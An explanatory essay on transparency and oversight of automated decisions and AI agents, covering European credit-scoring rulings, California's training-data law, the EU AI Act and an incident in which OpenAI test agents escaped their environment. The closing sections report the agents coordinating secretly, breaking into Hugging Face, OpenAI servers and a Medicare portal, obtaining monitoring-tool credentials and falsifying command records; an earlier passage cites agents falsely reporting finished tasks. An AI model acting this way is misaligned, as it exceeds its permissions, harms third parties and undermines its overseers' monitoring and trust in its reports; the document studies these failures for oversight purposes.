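That month the Austrian authority decided a case in which an energy supplier confirmed an online application and rejected it about a minute later. It found that no human was involved and that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 was decisive. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) held that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision and failed to explain it. It barred the agency from calculating scores on this applicant for automated decisions without his consent. According to datenschutz notizen, the supplier's own automated check was lawful because it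 was necessary for the contract, but the authority reprimanded the supplier for explaining it badly. The authority therefore held each company responsible for its own part, which avoids the gap that Kozuka found in Japan's guidelines.

Courts have since been stricter about who can use this right. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed in June 2026 that the right applies only when an automated decision has actually been made and significantly affects the person, not when one is merely possible.

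Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar position on 21 October 2026, when it overturned four Dresden judgments against Schufa. The Dresden court had ordered Schufa to disclose details such as how it weighted its criteria, without first establishing whether the scores had harmed the claimants. dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the federal court also eased the burden of proof, so courts will presume a score was decisive if Schufa sent it to a company that made an unfavourable decision at around that time.

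Schufa welcomed the ruling as confirming its practice on central points. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) rightly considers that reading too generous to Schufa. Schufa's 2023 letters listed scores and probabilities in a table and referred people to its website for the rest. The court found that these letters would be inadequate if the claimants turn out to have a right to an explanation.

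The requirement that people be harmed first follows from the wording of the GDPR, but it means they cannot demand an explanation until they have lost a loan or a flat. A German law that takes effect on 20 November 2026 drops that requirement for credit scoring, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). Schufa had already introduced a new score in March, which it says is easier for consumers to follow.

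### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

In CK's case, one person wanted information and a court could inspect the secret first. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, instead requires AI developers to inform the public. They must post high-level summaries of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system released since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). These include the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information.

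Grok's developer, xAI, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's argument that xAI's datasets and the way it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A rival that learned where xAI finds good data could go to the same source. In January the company asked the court to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports its arguments that the law is unconstitutionally vague and takes xAI's property without compensation. xAI also relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

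California defended AB 2013 as a consumer disclosure law that requires only a summary. People choosing an AI system may reasonably want to know whether it was trained on their personal data, and a developer can tell them this without disclosing the dataset.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as also finding that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as the privacy association IAPP (2026) reports, and California could keep enforcing the law while the case continued.

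The strength of xAI's claim depends on details that it apparently did not give. A summary can mention licensed news articles without revealing how xAI selected or filtered them. But if the secret is that xAI uses a particular source, naming the source reveals it. A judge could examine such a claim in a confidential filing, as an Austrian court can with a scoring formula. If xAI lost, though, it would have to publish the information and could not make it secret again, whereas Dun & Bradstreet might have to give part of its method only to CK.

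### Checking a score without seeing the model

Confidential review protects the firm, but few people will go to court over €10 a month. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors from computer science and law, proposed another kind of check, which would let people verify that a firm fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone. The paper argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated decision process to account. As with X's feed, readers cannot tell whether the published code is the code that decided their case.

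Their method combines two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: the firm publishes a short code that fixes its model without revealing it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a credit score, the process would be:

1. Before scoring anyone, the firm publishes C = H(M, r). M is the model, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly find a second model that gives the same C, so the firm cannot swap models later. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a simple model and testing their guess against C.
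2. The firm runs the model on an applicant's data *x* and obtains the score *s* = M(*x*).
3. It produces a proof that it knows an M and an r for which both C = H(M, r) and *s* = M(*x*) hold.
4. The applicant, or a consumer group on her behalf, checks the proof with a program that needs only C, *x*, *s* and the proof.

The proof can be convincing because many systems rewrite the calculation in a form that makes errors easy to expose, an equation between polynomials that holds everywhere only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. The firm first commits to its polynomials and then has to show that they match at a random point. If *d* is a million and there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible points, the chance that a false calculation passes is below one in 10<sup>32</sup>. Extra random values in the polynomials prevent the check from revealing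 anything about the model.

Proving time depends heavily on the size of the model. *zkGPT* (Wenjie Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports proving a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *zkPyTorch* (Tiancheng Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports about 150 seconds per token, or word fragment, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. These are the developers' own measurements, and different hardware would change them. But a conventional credit model with a few dozen factors is far smaller than GPT-2, so proving time is probably not the main obstacle to proving credit scores.

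Such a proof could also address the Vienna court's concern about false explanations. The second letter told Anna Gruber that she would have scored 53 without the unpaid bill. That score comes from running the same model on her data with the bill removed, so the firm can prove it against the same C. Gruber could then verify the explanation without seeing the rest of the model.

The firm has to make the commitment public, or it could show each applicant a different one. The phone company must also check the proof for the score it receives. Otherwise the firm could prove one score to the applicant and send the phone company another, which seems worth guarding against given CK's contradictory results.

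A proof can be valid even when the model or its data is flawed. If the committed model gives women lower scores because they are women, the firm can still prove that it calculated a particular woman's score as designed. The proof would also be valid if the model predicted missed payments badly, or if the unpaid bill in the data belonged to someone else with the same name. Proving that 33 is the correct output also does not help an applicant understand why the model produced it.

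Researchers can extend proofs to some of these questions. *FairZK* (Tianyu Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof of a fairness property for a model with 47 million parameters, which took 343 seconds to produce. But someone must still choose the measure of fairness, and common measures can conflict. For example, a model that treats applicants with the same payment history alike may still refuse one group more often than another.

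### Judge, auditor, applicant or public

| Audience | What disclosure reveals | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or authority | The model and the data relevant to one dispute, including other people's data if necessary | The firm's secrets and third parties, since the judge can pass on only a part | It is slow, and the judge may need an expert |
| Auditor | The model and its results for many people | The firm's secrets, through a duty of confidentiality | The auditor may depend on the firm for payment, and applicants learn nothing about their own cases |
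| Affected person | Their own data, its influence, and what would have changed the result | Most of the model and everyone else's data | The person cannot verify the explanation without a proof or outside help |
| Public | A summary, or the whole model | Details that a summary leaves out; if the firm publishes the model, almost nothing | Competitors can copy a published model and applicants can game it |

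An explanation to the applicant is the best way to find a mistake in one person's data, but it cannot reveal discrimination. Gruber's letter would look just as reasonable if the model deducted more points for moves in poor districts than in rich ones. An auditor can find that pattern by comparing thousands of scores, without publishing the model. The AI Act also requires authorities to keep such material confidential when they receive it. The public needs the auditor's results more than it needs the formula, provided the auditor also reports how it chose the sample and the measure of fairness.

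## The EU AI Act: logs, human oversight and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires much of what Japan's guidelines request. It follows the EU's approach to product safety, in which a company must make sure its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and authorities can later order it off the market. Most duties fall on companies that act as providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work.

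The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I), and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while the same technology summarising meeting notes is not. The Act has no separate category for agents, but they fit its definition of an AI system. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which most agents run.

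| Article | Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions that explain the system's output, limits and oversight measures | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
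| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, content generators and some other systems | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content and label deepfakes | August 2026, but December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
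| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data | August 2025, but August 2027 for older models |
| 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | August 2025, but August 2027 for older models |
| 78 | Authorities | Protect trade secrets, including source code | August 2025 |

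All these dates fall on the second day of the month. The first four rows have two dates because the duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). The European Union set these dates in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties by 16 and 12 months respectively. The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

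That is a fair reason for a delay, since companies would otherwise have had to guess how an inspector would judge their logs. But companies are installing agents now, before the duties begin. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. This exemption rewards companies that launch early, although agents change so often that many would probably soon lose it.

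### What a human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to ISO/IEC's definition of controllability. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
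- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", but this is still much firmer than Japan's request that developers "pay attention" to controllability. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police and border authorities if applying it would be disproportionate.

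In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a gap between Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26. They read the Act as requiring the provider to design and explain oversight measures, but not clearly requiring the deployer to carry them out. The deployer only has to follow the instructions in general, appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears.

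This reading seems too pessimistic. The provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions, and the deployer must follow those instructions when using the system. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the measures the provider has indicated, and that freedom makes little sense if deployers need not implement the measures. The gap is real when the instructions are vague, because a provider that writes only "ensure appropriate human supervision" gives the deployer almost nothing to follow.

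### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can proceed in stages:

1. It can start a dialogue with the provider.
2. It can formally request documents and information, giving its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
3. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
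4. It can ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information also risks a fine. An omission can be as damaging as a lie, as Cruise's first crash reports showed. The AI Office can also learn of problems from whistleblowers, a panel of scientific experts, and companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

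Most large developers have chosen to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. For the most capable models, the code requires providers to test how a model behaves inside an agent, with tools and a goal to pursue over time, not only how it answers single questions. Providers must always assess four risks, including loss of control.

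The code gives much less guidance on how to keep control. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it does not discuss oversight protocols or emergency stops at the model level. The code lists safeguards such as ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but leaves the choice to the provider. A provider could therefore document the danger thoroughly and still have considerable freedom in how it responds.

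The AI Office also has few people for the job. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff in six units, some of which promote AI rather than supervise it. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models mainly for risks from agents, had 30 staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put the AI Office's basic pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The independent experts who led the code's drafting wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

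Article 78 addresses some of the objections that American trading firms raised against Regulation AT. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it against leaks. National authorities can see a high-risk system's source code only after a reasoned request, and only if other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. The Commission can still announce that it has questioned a company, but confidentiality can keep much of the company's answer from the public.

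### One claim, three agents

A hypothetical case shows how the duties work when several companies supply parts of a system. In March 2028 Marta Lindner sends her private health insurer a bill for treatment on 3 February, which the clinic has written as 03/02/2028. The insurer uses three agents, each from a different supplier. The first reads the date as 2 March. The second finds that Lindner's policy ended on 29 February and marks the treatment as not covered. The third refuses the claim and emails her.

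The duties in Articles 12 to 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and this system may not be one. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling. An insurer that uses the agents only to settle bills could therefore argue that it has none of these duties. Lindner would still have a right to an explanation if software alone made the decision, as CK did in the case against Dun & Bradstreet. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that a company remains responsible for an agent's use of personal data, however autonomously the agent works.

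Suppose that the insurer also uses the agents' results to set its customers' premiums, which should bring the system within Annex III. The provider then depends on how the insurer obtained it:

- If the insurer had the three agents combined and runs the result under its own name, it is the provider of the whole system as well as its deployer.
- If one supplier sold the combination under its own brand, that supplier is the provider and the insurer is the deployer.
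- If the insurer bought three finished products and merely connected them, each supplier could say that it provided only its own product. The insurer might then call itself only a deployer, with nobody accepting responsibility for the whole.

The supplier of the bill-reading agent may sell it as a general tool and not intend it for insurance pricing. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, the supplier then has to exclude such uses consistently, including in its instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's other material suggests that such uses are feasible.

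If the insurer gives the tool a new, high-risk purpose, the insurer becomes its provider. After the Omnibus, the original supplier must give the insurer documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the supplier does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt its product for high-risk uses. An insurer that ignores such a warning takes on a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

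The logs might look like this:

| Agent | Input | Logged result | Does the log reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill reader | Image of the bill, with the date 03/02/2028 | Treatment on 2 March 2028 | Yes, if it includes the image |
| Cover checker | Treatment on 2 March 2028 | Not covered, because the policy ended on 29 February | No |
| Letter writer | Not covered | Refusal sent | No |

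The cover checker and the letter writer worked correctly with the data they received. An investigator who has only their logs would conclude that the refusal was right. Only the bill reader's log can reveal the mistake, and it may be on the supplier's servers.

The Act does not guarantee that anyone can combine the three logs. *Article 12*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring, but it does not require different suppliers to use the same claim number. Providers must retain the logs they control, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reprints part of the Act. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes, says that deployers must keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* shows that insurers and other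 financial institutions must keep their logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required banks and insurers to control the risks from their technology suppliers, partly through contracts. The insurer can use those contracts to demand the bill reader's logs and a common claim number. In this case, DORA may do more than Article 12 to make the error traceable.

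Each supplier can probably switch off its own agent if it hosts it, but none can stop the whole chain unless the insurer has given it that power. Stopping the bill reader prevents new mistakes, but the wrong date has already reached the cover checker, so the refusal will still go out. The most useful control point is just before the letter writer sends a refusal. If the insurer pauses the chain there, nobody receives a wrong refusal, but the halt is not entirely safe for Lindner because she still has to wait for her money.

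The insurer can reverse the refusal by paying the bill, and should then look for other people affected by the same error. Her case is unlikely to be the only one, because swapping the day and month produces a different valid date on 132 of the 366 days of 2028. The insurer would probably not have to report her case as a serious incident, a category meant for harm such as death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights.

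Lindner may be the person best placed to notice the mistake. A deployer must tell people when a high-risk system under Annex III helps to make a decision about them. It must also explain the system's role to anyone who asks and is significantly affected by the decision. Lindner may assume that the insurer is right if the email says only that her policy does not cover the treatment, but she can see immediately what went wrong if it says that she was treated on 2 March, after her policy had ended.

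### Do rules for one system fit a chain?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 "naively" assumes that a person can follow an agent's actions as they happen and stop or reverse them. Agents may act faster than people can read, and they can start sub-agents. They argue that a kill switch works only if its designers anticipated the event that should trigger it. Returning to a safe state may be impossible after an irreversible action.

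The objection about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A person can press a stop button because something looks wrong, even if no designer foresaw the problem. The point about irreversible actions is stronger, though it depends on the task. Nobody can recall an email once Lindner has read it, but the insurer can correct its effect. If an agent publishes her medical records, no correction can undo the harm.

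Nannini and colleagues raise the separate problem that an agent may evade oversight. A model can learn evasion from examples in its training data, or from earning a higher reward during training when it avoids a check. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, and in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety rules. They conclude that oversight has to work from outside the model. An agent can ignore an instruction not to delete emails, but it cannot delete them if its software gives it no delete function.

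The insurer could apply this by letting the letter writer draft refusals but requiring a person to check and release each one. Suppose the agents handle 10,000 claims a day and propose to refuse 800, and each check takes six minutes. Checking every claim would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 143 people working seven hours each. Checking only the refusals would take 80 hours, or 12 people. The insurer would pay some bills it should have refused, but it bears that loss itself.

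Nannini and colleagues suggest holding back only the actions that depend on a disputed step. The insurer could hold Lindner's refusal while the agents go on paying other customers. This would make oversight less disruptive, but the software would have to track how results depend on one another, and that is hard when each supplier can see only its own agent.

Both papers also describe the gap that Kozuka found in Japan's guidelines, where responsibility gets lost between companies. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". The company that builds an agent depends on information from the model's developer, which can't foresee every use. The makers of the tools an agent calls, such as a payment service or a database, are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. Their duties then depend mostly on contracts.

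The best reply to these criticisms is that the Act does not require a person to follow every exchange between agents. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a whole chain of agents as one system, so whoever assembles the chain must design logs and a stop function for all of it. Oversight must match the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context, so the Act does not demand human approval before every action, as Nannini and colleagues themselves note. A provider can have a person review harmless steps afterwards and approve in advance those that could cause serious harm.

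This reply works well for Lindner's insurer if the insurer accepts that it is the provider of the chain, but badly when agents from different companies meet without anyone having assembled them, for example when a customer's own agent negotiates with the insurer's. Each company can then comply for its own agent, but nobody has to design a stop function for the two agents together. A provider can also use the words "appropriate and proportionate" to argue that a difficult safeguard was unnecessary, much as it could have used "to the extent possible" in Japan's 2017 draft. The wording also doesn't help a regulator who needs records from several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information already collected under the Act, which would be a useful start.

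Supervision is also divided between national authorities, which generally oversee high-risk systems, and the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model. If one of the insurer's three suppliers uses its own model and the others use someone else's, the same refusal could involve both the AI Office and a national authority.

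Nannini and colleagues overstated the law in April 2026 when they wrote that companies could not currently put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways they cannot trace. The requirements they rely on did not yet apply to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. Their argument is better as a warning for December 2027, when a provider will have to show that an agent still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it.

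### The missing standards

The Act states its requirements broadly, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement.

The most relevant standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 covers how systems record events. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 only the quality management standard had completed its public consultation. The risk management standard alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC allowed six of the most delayed drafts to skip a final vote if the consultation went well, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. In July, Gardhouse and colleagues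 still expected the standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026.

The finished standards may not solve the problem of chains. The drafters have publicly recognised that agents need particular attention, but the standards have to suit every kind of AI system. Even a detailed standard can leave the hard decision to the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the relevant standard describes how to measure accuracy but does not set a required level.

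International standards have similar gaps. The draft ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, assumes that one system presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing a system's impact, has no method for including the people affected by a sub-agent's actions. Following either standard would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. If the European standards process fails, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which could require connected agents to share an identifier for each task.

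### Do human overseers catch errors?

The 12 people who check the insurer's refusals will help Lindner only if they notice the wrong date. If their screens show only the conclusion that her policy had ended, they will probably approve the refusal. Even with the original bill in front of them, they may trust the agent's reading of it.

Qazi and colleagues tested this kind of trust in a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors with sound advice scored about 85% on average and the others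 about 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

The trial is small, and diagnosing a written case differs from treating a patient. It had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect. But it shows that trained professionals who have been told to be critical still follow wrong advice often enough to matter. Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

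In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people supervised Claude Code, its agent for writing software, in everyday use. New users let the agent work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work it does between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

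Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, and it may be a better use of their attention, but the figures measure only interruptions, so they cannot show how many mistakes users missed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people trusting its agent with more work. In a separate post on Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but users who approve nearly every request can easily stop reading them.

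Adding a second reviewer may help little if both reviewers see the same misleading summary, because they will tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 30% of errors, the share missed by both could stay close to 30%, whereas it would be only 9% if they erred independently. The insurer would gain more by showing one reviewer the original bill next to the agent's reading of it.

The insurer could also test its reviewers by occasionally adding refusals with known errors to their queue and recording how many they catch. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but the results would give a regulator much better evidence of effective oversight than a certificate showing that the reviewers had attended a course.

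## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: who could see, who could stop them, who was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their permitted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's computers stored the agents' messages and written reasoning during the attack, but OpenAI did not notice what was happening. Hugging Face detected the attack but could not tell whose agents were responsible.

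The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. With those safeguards off, safety depended mainly on the closed test environment. Japan's 2017 draft exempted such environments if their security was sufficient.

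### From the first signs to the public reports

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had shared an improvised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

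| Date in 2026 | Signal or record | Who saw it | What they stopped | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent's use of a message board and disallowed internet access | An internal OpenAI team | Nothing, as far as OpenAI's reports show | Apparently not the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning | OpenAI's on-call staff | Nothing | Apparently not the same leaders, at least about the message board |
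| 5–6 July | An outage and an unauthorised account on an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders | The service, until they had rebuilt it | The software's supplier |
| 8–13 July | The agents' messages and reasoning | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing | Nobody |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face's log of the attack of 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security team | The agents' access to its systems | Law enforcement and, on 16 July, the public |
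| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI, then credentials that both companies recognised | OpenAI, then both companies | The ExploitGym runs | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| 26 August | Collected messages and transcripts | OpenAI and the outside investigators | Nothing more, since OpenAI had already shut down the research model | The public, in two reports |

The on-call staff came closest to preventing the attack. On 27 June they traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using an internal service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overloaded that service. Responders rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

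OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. At least two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. OpenAI published two accounts of these warnings on 26 August. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should" have. The second version is fairer, because by 27 June staff knew which test the activity came from and had considered stopping it.

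Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. It closed the agents' way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that it had responded more slowly to the weekend attack.

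On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again because it had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. OpenAI learned that it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, a detail that Willison (2026) singles out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

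### The missing feedback

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP, a method of analyzing accidents for failures of control as well as broken parts. Like ISO/IEC, Leveson treats control as a loop of commands and feedback. Analysts using STAMP also examine the controller's model of the process, because the controller uses that model to choose each command.

A controller that misunderstands the system can give a sensible command, see it carried out correctly and still cause an accident. OpenAI's response on 5 July fits this description. Responders saw a compromised server and appropriately took it offline, withdrew credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. They did not realise that agents in separate test runs were working together, so restarting the tests seemed safe.

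The feedback loop had failed before, in a different way each time. In late May the feedback reached a team but apparently went no further. On 27 June it reached people who could have had the run stopped, but they judged it harmless. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but an alert about hacking is presumably easy to dismiss when it comes from a test that asks agents to hack.

From 8 July OpenAI had almost no feedback about the agents' behaviour. It already used chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. These covered many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The agents' reasoning was unusually frank, so a monitor would not have had to infer much. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal.

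Hugging Face was running a separate control loop. It had good feedback and could shut the agents out, but it could not stop them because they ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could have stopped them but lacked the feedback. Nothing connected the two companies until the credentials matched on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. During that week, OpenAI's agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems.

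### Ten days to stop one model

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool, so the agents could have threatened OpenAI's ability to monitor them.

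Some use of the research model continued after the test runs ended. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using models from the same family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A kill switch for a single run is simple to build, but to stop all use of a model, an operator also needs a complete list of what is running and where.

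Earlier agents had also left keys and code behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the keys and code.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could question OpenAI's researchers and read unredacted transcripts, but could not search the company's systems themselves or run the research model.

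In the first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues corrected this account, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained them. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

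The investigation's findings also depended on which transcripts OpenAI selected. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and for the third visit OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. Wijk and colleagues say the additional transcripts led them to revise their report significantly.

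Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It missed data, made up differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. A model from another company would have been a better choice, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

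The records were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had replaced the records of some commands with false ones. These were small and obvious trials, and the investigators found no case of an agent deleting its history. They could not rule out such deletions, because the copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held it. An audit trail for agents therefore has to be kept where neither the agents nor the company can alter or delete it.

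Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only a few days in July. The investigators say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though the investigators say the report marks every removal that was important to their conclusions. The outside report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the only account of who at OpenAI saw the warnings is OpenAI's own.

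### Medicare and RubyGems

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and the public a day later. It was much slower to report that its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. OpenAI's long public post of 26 August does not mention Medicare.

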